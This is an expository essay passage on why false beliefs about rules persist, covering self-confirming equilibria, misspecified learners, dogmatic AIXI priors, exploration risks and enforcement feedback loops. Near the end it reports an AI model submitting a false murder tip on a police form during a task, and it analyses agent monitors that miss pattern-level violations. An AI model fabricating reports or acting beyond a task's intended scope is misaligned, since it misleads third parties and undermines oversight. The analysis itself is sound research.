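A decision point is one step off the path if a single departure from usual behavior leads to it. When nobody commits crimes, the accuser's choice is one step off, because a crime alone leads to it. The fate of an innocent person in the river is two steps off, because reaching it requires a crime and then a lie. In the lightning game, the false belief concerns what follows directly from a crime, so it is only one step off.

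Fudenberg and Levine build on this difference with the subgame-confirmed equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which play is a self-confirming equilibrium in every part of the game that starts one step off the path. Players must therefore be right about the consequences of their own single departures, but they may be wrong about what would follow a second one.

The crime-free outcome of the river game passes this test. If accusers are truthful, the suspect does best to stay honest. After a crime, telling the truth is the accuser's best response to a belief that is never tested as long as accusers tell the truth. The crime-free outcome of the lightning game fails because it is not even a Nash equilibrium.

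The same reasoning applies to more ordinary rules. Suppose cyclists take the road because they believe the warden will fine them for riding in the park. The warden's reaction is one step off the equilibrium path, so patient cyclists will test it. Suppose they also believe that the town doubles the fine of anyone who appeals. To test that, a cyclist would have to ride in the park, be fined and then appeal. If the town rarely fines cyclists, the belief about appeals could long outlast the belief about the park.

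The central theorem covers games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, nobody moves twice in one round, and no player's own choices can lead to a tie in that player's payoffs. It also requires that only Nature randomizes, and only off the equilibrium path. Under these conditions, every subgame-confirmed equilibrium produces the same visible behavior as some patiently stable state.

In the proof, long-lived players on the path spend a shrinking share of their lives on experiments, so play seldom reaches points off the path. The players who would act at those points come to expect few chances to do so. If the expected frequency is small enough compared with $(1-\rho)^2$, no experiment there is worthwhile, and these players act on their initial beliefs.

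The theorem shows that a superstition *can* last, not that it will. To prove this, Fudenberg and Levine choose starting beliefs strong enough that a handful of observations cannot overturn them. People who start with more doubt might experiment and find out that the superstition is false. The theorem also doesn't explain how a society would arrive at the superstition.

They have also not proved the converse, that only subgame-confirmed equilibria can be patiently stable, though they conjecture it for a wider class of games. They do show that a patiently stable state must be a Nash equilibrium in which nobody makes a known mistake on the last move, which is enough to rule out the lightning and the game without a river.

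### What accidents would reveal

Real people don't follow equilibrium strategies perfectly. Crimes happen in every society, some witnesses lie, and each deviation produces evidence that nobody set out to collect. Fudenberg and Levine concede in *Superstition and Rational Learning* that no superstition can last if play reaches every decision point a fixed share of the time.

Their answer is that, for any given discount factor, the superstition survives if accidental false accusations and accidental crimes are both rarer than certain thresholds. Accidental false accusations provide direct evidence about the river, while accidental crimes do so indirectly, by giving accusers more opportunities and so more reason to experiment. But the threshold for crimes falls to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, so if accidental crimes occur at a fixed rate, the superstition breaks down when people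 are patient enough.

The threshold falls quickly as the accuser becomes more patient. With a discount factor of 0.95, the accuser experiments only if an opportunity arises in at least 84% of periods. The threshold is 16% at 0.99 and 1.6% at 0.999. If accidental crimes give each accuser one opportunity in a hundred periods, the belief survives at all three discount factors, but it would not survive at 0.9995, where the threshold is 0.8%.

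Fudenberg and Levine therefore treat the steady states with long but finite lives, rather than the limit itself, as the description of reality. In those states, some crimes and false accusations occur, and a few people discover that they gain by lying, but too few to upset the norm. This defense depends on the somewhat doubtful assumption that players learn only from their own games. If a few false accusers told others what they had learned, they could weaken the superstition much more than the model allows.

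Accidents can also mislead learners. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper, an international agency wants two countries to grant monopolies to foreign investors. A unit of investment is worth a total of 3 to the country and the investor under a monopoly, and 4 under competition. Occasionally, one country's government refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's economists see investment disappear wherever there is no monopoly and conclude that monopolies are necessary. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay and each unit would be worth 4 in total instead of 3, but the accidents never include that case. Even if each government refused independently 10% of the time, both would refuse only 1% of the time.

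Untested beliefs are less likely to last where people can vary an act slightly and see the result quickly. Fudenberg and Levine doubt, for instance, that firms keep prices fixed out of a mistaken belief that any change would lose money, because prices and costs shift all the time and firms get plenty of feedback. A forbidden act is often harder to try in small amounts, since even riding halfway through the park breaks the rule.

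### Learners whose explanations leave out the truth

The cyclist on the road considers it possible that the park is open, so good evidence could convince her. Other learners, whom economists call misspecified, start with a set of explanations that does not include the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define a steady state for such learners. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player acts optimally given their beliefs, and believes whichever of their explanations best fits the data that everyone's behavior generates.

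The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q(y\mid a)$ is the true probability of result $y$ after act $a$, and $q_\theta(y\mid a)$ is its probability under explanation $\theta$, the divergence is

$$K(\theta,a)=E\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid a)}{q_\theta(y\mid a)}\right],$$

where the average is over results that really occur. It is zero if the explanation predicts the results of the act perfectly, and larger the worse it does. The learner ends up believing only explanations with the lowest average divergence, and the average counts each act as often as the learner performs it. An act that the learner never performs has no weight, so an explanation can be badly wrong about it at no cost.

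Suppose a park is closed to bicycles on weekends only, and a warden fines every weekend rider. One cyclist assumes that the chance of a fine is the same every day. She rides daily and is fined twice a week, so her best-fitting estimate of that chance is 2/7. If she gains 1 from a ride without a fine and loses 2 from a ride with one, she expects an average gain of 5/7 − 4/7 = 1/7 per ride and keeps riding every day. She gains 1 a week in total, but would gain 5 if she rode only on weekdays.

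This cyclist receives a clear violation signal every Saturday and Sunday but keeps breaking the rule, because none of her explanations distinguishes Saturday from Tuesday. If the loss were 3 instead of 2, she would expect to lose 1/7 per ride and would stop riding in the park, even on the five days when it is open. The same wrong assumption can therefore produce endless violations or a lasting false prohibition, depending on the size of the loss. More riding would not correct the error in either case, because it would only confirm her estimate of 2/7.

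Esponda and Pouzo (2026) draw the same contrast in their later review, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. A player in a self-confirming equilibrium can have a correct model of the game and be wrong only about situations that never arise. For a misspecified learner, the best available theory may be wrong even about daily experience.

A misspecified learner's beliefs may also never settle. Esponda and Pouzo describe someone who repeatedly tosses a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time. Both fit equally badly, so the learner keeps switching between being nearly sure of one and nearly sure of the other.

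Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, ask what happens if a few people start to consider more explanations than everyone else. In their model, each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and ways of interpreting the data spread if they lead to better payoffs. An equilibrium resists this change if behavior returns to what it was before.

Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that every self-confirming equilibrium resists every such change. The existing beliefs already fit the data perfectly, so people who consider a wider set of explanations have no reason to act differently. Someone on the road who starts to wonder whether the park's rule varies by day still has no data from the park. The daily rider's error is easier to dislodge, because a neighbor who studied her record with the day of the week in mind would see the pattern, ride only on weekdays and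 do better. Changes that force people to experiment would dislodge self-confirming errors too, but Fudenberg and Lanzani expect such changes to be rare and set them aside.

But a better-fitting explanation does not always lead to better choices. In one example, people choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5 and pay a tax that rises steeply above a certain income. The best choice is 4, and people who assume a flat tax rate choose 5. A few of them then allow for a rate that rises smoothly with income. This explanation fits the data better, but the data come from incomes close to the point where the rate jumps, so they conclude that the tax rises steeply at every income. They choose 3 and end up with less than before, so the flat-rate assumption persists.

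### Beliefs that make themselves true

The beliefs described so far stay false however many people hold them. An open park stays open even if cyclists avoid it, and innocent people can still drown even if accusers are honest. A belief about a social norm can be different, because a norm consists partly of what people do and expect of one another. Suppose most residents wrongly think that one doesn't cycle in the park. Nobody cycles there, newcomers notice and conform, and eventually the rare cyclist gets disapproving looks, by which point the belief has become true. Such a belief is self-fulfilling, whereas a self-confirming error stays false without being exposed.

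*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes software agents that create norms in this way. The agents live in a simulated orchard, where they earn rewards by eating apples and must keep a river clean for the apples to grow back. Each agent considers 68 possible norms, initially gives each a 5% probability, and assumes that the others already know and follow whatever norms exist. If another agent passes up an apple within easy reach, the observer becomes more confident that some norm forbids taking it.

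In one experiment, three such agents started with no established norms. Each tried out norms that it thought might hold, the others took this behavior as evidence, and within 300 steps the group had converged on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose, and a rule against moving while facing east was among the most common.

No agent in the experiment punished another. The agents complied because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had designed them to incur an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. Compliance and shared expectations were therefore enough to turn a mistaken guess into a norm. Disapproving neighbors would give people another reason to comply, but the experiment did not test that.

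Watching others can also produce false beliefs that persist. When a single learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms, it acquired 83% of the real norms by the end, but only 32% of the norms it acquired were real. Some of the extra ones were variations on real norms. Others came from situations that never arose. For example, the learner concluded that it must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because it had never seen anyone do so. The other agents had kept the river cleaner than that.

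Prohibitions also passed easily from one generation to the next. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones that knew no norms, a prohibition against taking too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, whereas obligations such as cleaning the river faded even when agents lived 600. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from all five other agents because they all obeyed it, but could learn an obligation only from agents in the role it applied to.

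A test of a self-fulfilling norm is harder to interpret than a test of an ordinary false belief. Someone who breaks an imagined norm that everyone else has adopted may meet real disapproval and correctly conclude that the norm exists, but they can't tell from the disapproval that the norm began as a mistake. The test can also weaken the norm it is meant to detect. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, each visible violation makes the other agents less confident that there is a norm.

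## Starting beliefs under which testing never pays

In Fudenberg and Levine's lightning game, patient people eventually tested what they had learned as children, because their starting beliefs left some doubt and a single lightning strike would do only limited harm. Other starting beliefs rule out testing from the first day, however patient the agent is and even without a false alarm. The clearest case comes from the theory of AIXI, an idealized learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

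### A prior that punishes every deviation

AIXI's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with. The usual rule gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, so many different priors fit it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy a computer could carry out, some of these priors make AIXI stick to it.

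The construction starts from an ordinary prior. The mixture, $\xi$, is the average of all environments' predictions, weighted by that prior. The construction then takes a policy $\pi$, such as always taking the road around the park, and defines one more environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the mixture. Once the agent deviates, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. Their "dogmatic prior" gives $\nu$ a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some probability.

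Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has seen a history $h$. By Bayes' rule, its probability for $\nu$ is now

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The probability of the history cancels out because it is the same under $\nu$ and the mixture. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent starts out 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell and is still 99% sure after a million days on the road.

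A policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1, as the rewards do. If the agent deviates from $\pi$, it expects a value of 0 with probability 0.99 and at most 1 otherwise, so the expected value of deviating is at most 0.01. Since $\nu$ agrees with the mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, staying with $\pi$ has the same value as it does under the mixture. If that value exceeds 0.01, staying is the only optimal choice.

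The agent deviates from its policy only when it expects almost nothing from continuing to follow it. For example, if the best deviation has an expected value of 0.5 under the ordinary mixture, the agent deviates once the expected value of staying falls below about 0.005. While AIXI follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. It will therefore eventually abandon a nearly worthless policy, but it can follow a mediocre one forever.

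Leike and Hutter's example is an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the agent sticks with it for an average reward of 1/3, though it could get 1/2 by tossing a coin. An agent that cared only about the next reward would do better, because it would deviate at the first bit it expected $\pi$ to get wrong, where it had nothing to lose. Patience helped people discover the truth about lightning, but here it strengthens the error, because the imagined punishment lasts for as long as the agent cares about the future.

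### Is the prior too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter call the programming language behind the dogmatic prior unnatural, but note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that translating programs between the language and a reference language add few extra bits, but the result would then depend on the choice of reference. The dogmatic language even does well on one half of this test, since with $\varepsilon=0.01$, running ordinary programs in it takes only 7 extra bits.

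A bad prior does much less harm to a system that only makes predictions. It sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so for a computable sequence the choice of language changes its total number of errors only by a constant. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because its prior also determines which data it sees.

Less extreme priors also cause trouble. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior learns to act optimally, even on average over time, in every computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that resembles a ban that may one day be lifted. A safe act always yields a reward of 1/2. A second act yields 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent has a discount factor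 of 0.9 and thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes.

Trying the second act on the first day is worthwhile, since a plan that does so has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

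which is less than 0.5. If the second act starts to pay at step 150, the agent will never find out.

Some settings protect the agent. A Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it can always get back to any earlier situation and looks further ahead as time goes on. Knowing one's own payoffs can also help, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. In repeated games where players see every move and know what each outcome is worth to them, false beliefs about situations that never arise lead only to behavior that a Nash equilibrium could also produce. Players who must also learn their payoffs lack this protection, because they can go on believing that any deviation would be catastrophic. Agents unsure of the rules are usually in this position, since a penalty is part of the payoff.

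### Forced exploration and acts that cannot be undone

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) analyze a simple method in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a stretch of time as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. They prove that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero under any prior that gives the true environment some probability.

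Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one draw in a hundred picks an environment other than $\nu$. The agent then follows the best policy for that environment, which usually deviates from $\pi$ at some point. If a reward arrives after the deviation, it refutes $\nu$, and belief in $\nu$ no longer keeps the agent following $\pi$.

But if the punishment is real, the agent makes the same draws, sooner or later deviates, and gets 0 forever after. The theorem still holds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in hell every policy is equally good. To bound the agent's total losses from the start, Leike and colleagues have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

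Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is general. Suppose an agent is certain to eventually act optimally in every computable environment, and it has tried some action only five times. One computable environment matches all of the agent's experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth try. If the agent never makes that try, it fails to be optimal there. The same argument applies to the seventh try and every later one, so the agent must keep trying every action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. The dogmatic prior has the opposite effect, because it makes the agent wrongly expect its first deviation to bring the lowest reward forever.

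If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it permanently loses any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They regard incapacitation as a serious loss too, because an agent with normal powers in the real world could hardly avoid having such opportunities.

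The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Even without that assumption, the main exploring agents in the literature, including the one that uses random draws, try everything. The theorem gives no time by which the disaster must happen. It also doesn't apply to an agent that rules out some environments in advance, but such an agent is no longer guaranteed to find every mistake.

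If an agent is guaranteed to eventually correct every false prohibition it believes in, it will also break the true ones. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring for similar reasons, and propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

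### Dislike of unknown odds

An agent can also refuse to test an act without a belief as extreme as the dogmatic prior. Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Battigalli and colleagues prove that as agents become more averse to ambiguity, every existing self-confirming equilibrium remains one and new ones can appear. This happens because disliking unknown odds lowers the value of untried acts but not of the familiar one, which is the status quo bias mentioned earlier.

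In one game, a player can keep to a low-stakes guessing game, which she knows from experience pays 1.5 on average, or move to a high-stakes game that pays 4 if she matches an opponent's choice of heads or tails and 0 otherwise. A player who is neutral toward ambiguity will always move to the high-stakes game, because whatever probability she gives to heads, the better of her two guesses has an expected payoff of at least 2.

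Now suppose she thinks that potential opponents either all choose heads or all choose tails, and that both cases are equally likely. In a related example, Battigalli and colleagues represent ambiguity aversion by a number $\alpha$, where 1 means neutrality and higher values mean more aversion. By their formula, guessing heads is worth

$$\left(\tfrac12\times 4^{1/\alpha}+\tfrac12\times 0^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}=2^{\,2-\alpha}.$$

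Guessing heads or tails is worth 2 to a neutral player, 1.41 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 1 at $\alpha=2$. If $\alpha$ is above about 1.42, the player stays with the low-stakes game for good, although no belief could have kept a neutral player there.

The theorem requires players to observe their own payoffs. The effect also disappears if players can commit to a random device, because a coin toss between heads and tails guarantees an average of 2 in the second game whatever the opponents do.

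A single act that may be forbidden offers no such hedge, and an ambiguity-averse agent abstains at a lower probability of a ban than a neutral agent does. Say the act is worth 4 if permitted and 0 if forbidden, and the familiar alternative is worth 1.5. A neutral agent abstains if it puts the probability of a ban above 62.5%, while an agent with $\alpha=2$ abstains above about 39%. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of effect in a model of a single decision maker. Ambiguity aversion tends to discourage experiments even where it leaves the set of possible resting points unchanged, which makes the decision maker more likely to get stuck in a "certainty trap".

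### The five-and-ten problem

The agents above are all unsure about their surroundings. An agent that knows its surroundings completely can still misjudge an act it never takes, if it also reasons about its own behavior. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible.

The agent is a program that has access to its own code and to the code of its tiny universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x$, and if I take the $10, I get $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find none.

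The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, one can prove the statement itself. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If there were a proof of $P$, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of $P$ would then be true, and so would the second, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not be taking the $10. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent's code is simple enough that this can be proved. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof, so the agent finds it and takes the $5.

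The statement "If I take the $10, I get $0" is logically correct but wrong about what would happen if the agent took the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the agent needed a long search to make this mistake.

Agents that learn from experience can make a similar mistake. Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent whose beliefs are the prices in an internal betting market. A trader with most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. Because of these bets, the agent doesn't take the $10, which voids them. The trader therefore loses nothing and can place the same bets in the next round.

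### Proposed repairs

If the agent looked for short proofs first, it would take the $10 in this example, because the true consequences of both choices are easy to prove. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, while proofs of the true consequences do get much longer.

Another idea is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, for instance because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant object that the misleading proof often still works in the cases the agent considers normal. Uncertainty also doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left.

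Meulemans and colleagues need beliefs about acts of zero probability for a different purpose. They take a series of beliefs that give every act some probability, let the probability of the unused act shrink to zero, and use the limit of the agent's expectations about that act. This avoids dividing zero by zero, but different series can lead to different expectations, and experience gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. Theories of agents that predict their own actions sometimes deal with this difficulty by adding an assumption. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), earlier results about one such variant of AIXI require it to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition that nobody had shown to hold for any class of policies and environments.

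A designer could also force the agent to take each available act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. This gives the agent real data about the $10, and in Garrabrant's version of the problem, the learning agent ends up taking the $10 almost every time. But he notes that an agent that makes many decisions may eventually take a disastrous act this way.

A random trial can also mislead an agent about the results of doing the same thing regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single theft on a random impulse might benefit the guard, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it and may see no point in punishing a one-time lapse. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant whose policy was to steal. If the guard learns from the random theft that stealing is beneficial,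 the guard will wrongly believe that it is permitted.

Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that there is no satisfactory account of how an agent should evaluate an act it knows it won't take. They don't predict that intelligent machines will fail to take the $10, and people have no trouble taking it.

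## Forbidden acts that bring no visible penalty

Silence after a forbidden act misleads an agent most when the agent overestimates how often someone enforces the rule.

Suppose a town has closed its park to bicycles. A cyclist who gives even odds to a ban rides through the park to work. She believes that wardens would stop half of all rides if there were a ban, and would never stop anyone if there were none. If she starts with a probability $p$ of a ban and thinks wardens catch a share $e$ of violations, her probability after $n$ quiet rides is

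$$\frac{p\,(1-e)^n}{p\,(1-e)^n+(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $e=0.5$, five quiet rides lower her probability that riding is forbidden to 1/33, or about 3%. In fact, wardens stop only 2% of rides, so five quiet rides in a closed park have a probability of $0.98^5$, or about 90%. Had she known the true rate, the same five rides would have lowered her probability only to 47%.

| Quiet rides | Belief in a ban if she expects wardens to stop half of rides | Belief in a ban if she knows they stop 2% | Chance of such a quiet run in a closed park |
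|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 49% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 47% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 45% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 40% | 67% |

Her error about the rule comes entirely from her error about enforcement, and a fine may come too late to correct her. Suppose she believes that wardens in an open park would fine her by mistake on one ride in a thousand. After 20 rides without a fine, she puts the chance of a ban at about one in a million. A fine is 500 times as likely under a ban as without one, but that raises her probability only to about one in 2,000, so she attributes the fine to a warden's mistake. The next fine comes 50 rides later on average, and the rides without a fine in between lower her probability far more than the first fine raised it. If she never questions her belief that wardens catch half of all violators, she is a misspecified learner like the daily rider fined every weekend, and she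 grows surer each year that the park is open. If she did question it, she would eventually notice that she is fined more often than she would be in an open park but less often than in a well-patrolled closed one.

### Penalties that arrive late

Delayed penalties also make going unpunished weaker evidence that an act is allowed, even when every violator is eventually penalized. Let $e$ be the probability that a violation is ever penalized, and $F(t)$ the share of those penalties that arrive within $t$ days. The probability that a violation has brought no penalty after $t$ days is then $1-eF(t)$. If a camera catches every cyclist but the letters take 30 days, $F(t)$ is zero for the first month, so a month without a penalty is no evidence that cycling is allowed. A cyclist who rides there daily and expects wardens to stop half of all violators on the spot would end the same month thinking the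 chance of a ban is about one in a billion.

By the time the first letter arrives, she has already committed 30 violations. Another 29 letters will follow even if she stops that day. Unless the letters give the dates of the rides, she may conclude that stopping made no difference.

A software agent may never receive a signal that arrives after its task has ended. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a form and falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but they did not rule out submitting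 forms.

The police site flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it or objected. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. These events don't show whether the model had inferred from its instructions that it was allowed to submit the form. If it had, nothing during the run would have corrected that inference, and an agent with a memory file could have recorded the submission as a method that works. Any correction now has to come through the developer. The Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

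### What trivial rules reveal about enforcement

The cyclist could interpret her quiet rides properly if she knew how often the town enforces its rules, and she can learn something about that from other rules. Suppose she treats every value of the enforcement rate $e$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Five quiet rides then lower her probability of a ban from 50% to 14%. If she has first watched ten people walk across a lawn marked "keep off the grass" without being stopped, she expects little enforcement, and the same five rides lower her probability only to 41%.

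*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that whole groups benefit from having rules like the one about the lawn. It calls a rule silly if following it has no direct material effect on anyone else, and important if it does. Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, for example, men use only dark feathers on their arrows. Bright feathers would presumably fly just as well, but the others mock the one man who uses them, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village. Anyone who sees this learns that the group enforces its rules, without anyone having to break an important one by stealing or hurting someone.

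In their model, 100 agents know all the rules but not what share of the group punishes violations. Each interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and an outsider. The outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Agents may leave the group for a payoff of zero. An agent that leaves learns nothing more and so never returns, just as the agent in the alarm example never tried its act again.

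Silly interactions add to the important ones rather than replace them. If 9,999 of every 10,000 interactions are silly, an agent that watches 100 interactions can expect only 0.01 of them to be important, so it gets a good estimate of the share of punishers before it risks much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as the silly share approaches 1, the value of knowing the exact share of punishers in advance falls to zero, provided that punishers lose nothing by showing their type.

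In other simulations, 60% of agents were punishers, so staying in the group was worthwhile, but the agents had become unsure of this. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had actually dropped to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the better response. These benefits depend on silly rules placing little burden on agents. When agents already had a confident and accurate estimate of the share of punishers, the extra rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them collapsed if that burden was heavy enough.

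The model also assumes that a punisher punishes every violation, whether silly or important. Real wardens might ignore people on the lawn and fine every cyclist, or do the reverse. A cyclist who assumes both rules are enforced alike would then go from not knowing how they are enforced to having a false belief about it.

Later work uses silly rules to study learning. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to groups of agents that learn by trial and error. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 arbitrary rules, such as writing more than 400 words, to test whether language models can pick up norms from a community that enforces them without stating them. Because the rules are unlikely to appear in the models' training data, a model that follows one has probably learned it from the community.

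### Checks that miss the pattern

More frequent patrols would help the cyclist, because each ride either breaks the rule or does not. Other rules apply to a pattern of conduct. Suppose a town allows occasional rides through the park but forbids commuting through it daily. A warden who checks only for bells will never catch a commuter, even by checking every bicycle.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, presents a theorem about this problem for AI agents that carry out delegated tasks. Let $A_0$ be the set of traces (sequences of actions) that the agent's authorization allows, and let $g(\tau)$ be 1 if the monitor flags trace $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes "local observability", meaning that the monitor checks individual actions against fixed rules and ignores the overall pattern. It concludes that no function of $g$ can determine whether a trace belongs to $A_0$.

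The proof takes an allowed trace $\tau_1$ and a forbidden trace $\tau_2$, neither of which the monitor flags. Any function $f$ of the signal returns $f(0)$ for both, so it is wrong about one of them. The boundary is therefore not identifiable from the signal, meaning that another candidate boundary would produce the same data. In one simulated run, the two safest of six tools fell from 72% of the agent's actions at the start to 26% at the end, and the monitor flagged nothing in either period.

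The theorem's stated conditions are too weak to support its conclusion, because they require only that some traces are allowed and others are not. Suppose the only rule is "never use the delete command", and the monitor flags every use of it. Both conditions hold and the monitor is local, but its signal identifies the boundary perfectly. To find an unflagged forbidden trace, Fernandez starts with any forbidden trace, replaces its flagged actions with safe ones, and argues that the result is still forbidden. That can work if the trace breaks a rule about the overall pattern, but if its only violation was a delete command, the replacement makes it allowed.

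The conclusion holds when the boundary depends on a pattern that the monitor ignores, but this does little more than restate the assumption. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement mechanism known to the author is local, but rate limits and spending caps are common and depend on what the agent has already done. The simulations add little support because the agent did not have the two forbidden tools and its chains of delegation never came near the limit, so the monitor had no chance to flag anything.

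As a remedy, Fernandez proposes recording the agent's mix of actions during its first 50 steps and comparing later behavior with that record. In three simulated scenarios, the resulting score crossed a warning threshold between 80 and 208 steps after the agent's behavior began to change. But the score measures whether behavior has changed, not whether it is allowed. A switch from one allowed mix of actions to another could therefore set off the warning. If an agent broke the rules from the start, its violations would be part of the record against which its later behavior was compared.

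### Enforcers who look where they expect violations

Enforcers can make self-confirming errors just as the agents they watch can, because enforcers choose where to look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) describes a police force whose software predicts where crime will occur. The force sends officers there, and the crimes they discover become data for the next prediction.

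The mathematical model is an urn. Suppose a town has two parks and one warden, and an urn starts with one ball for each park. Every morning, the warden draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching park. If the patrol finds a violation, the warden adds another ball for that park.

If both parks have the same rate of violations, the first park's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one park will end up with more than 90% of the patrols. If violations are even slightly more common in one park, its share of the patrols tends toward 100%, and the records will make it look like the only park with a problem.

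Cyclists in the neglected park hardly ever meet the warden. If they expect a normal level of patrols, they will come to believe that cycling is permitted there and will ride more. The warden, who seldom visits, is slow to notice the increase. The warden's mistake about where violations happen and the cyclists' mistake about the rule then help sustain each other.

Reports from residents can help, since they arrive whether or not a warden is present. Ensign and Friedler show that such reports weaken the feedback but do not remove it unless the force also changes what it feeds into the software. In the urn, the warden can do this by adding a ball for each violation found with a probability equal to the *other* park's current share of the balls. If the shares are $a$ and $b$ and the violation rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the expected additions per day are $ab\lambda_A$ and $ab\lambda_B$.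 Both share the factor $ab$, so over time the ratio of balls in the urn approaches the true ratio of the violation rates.

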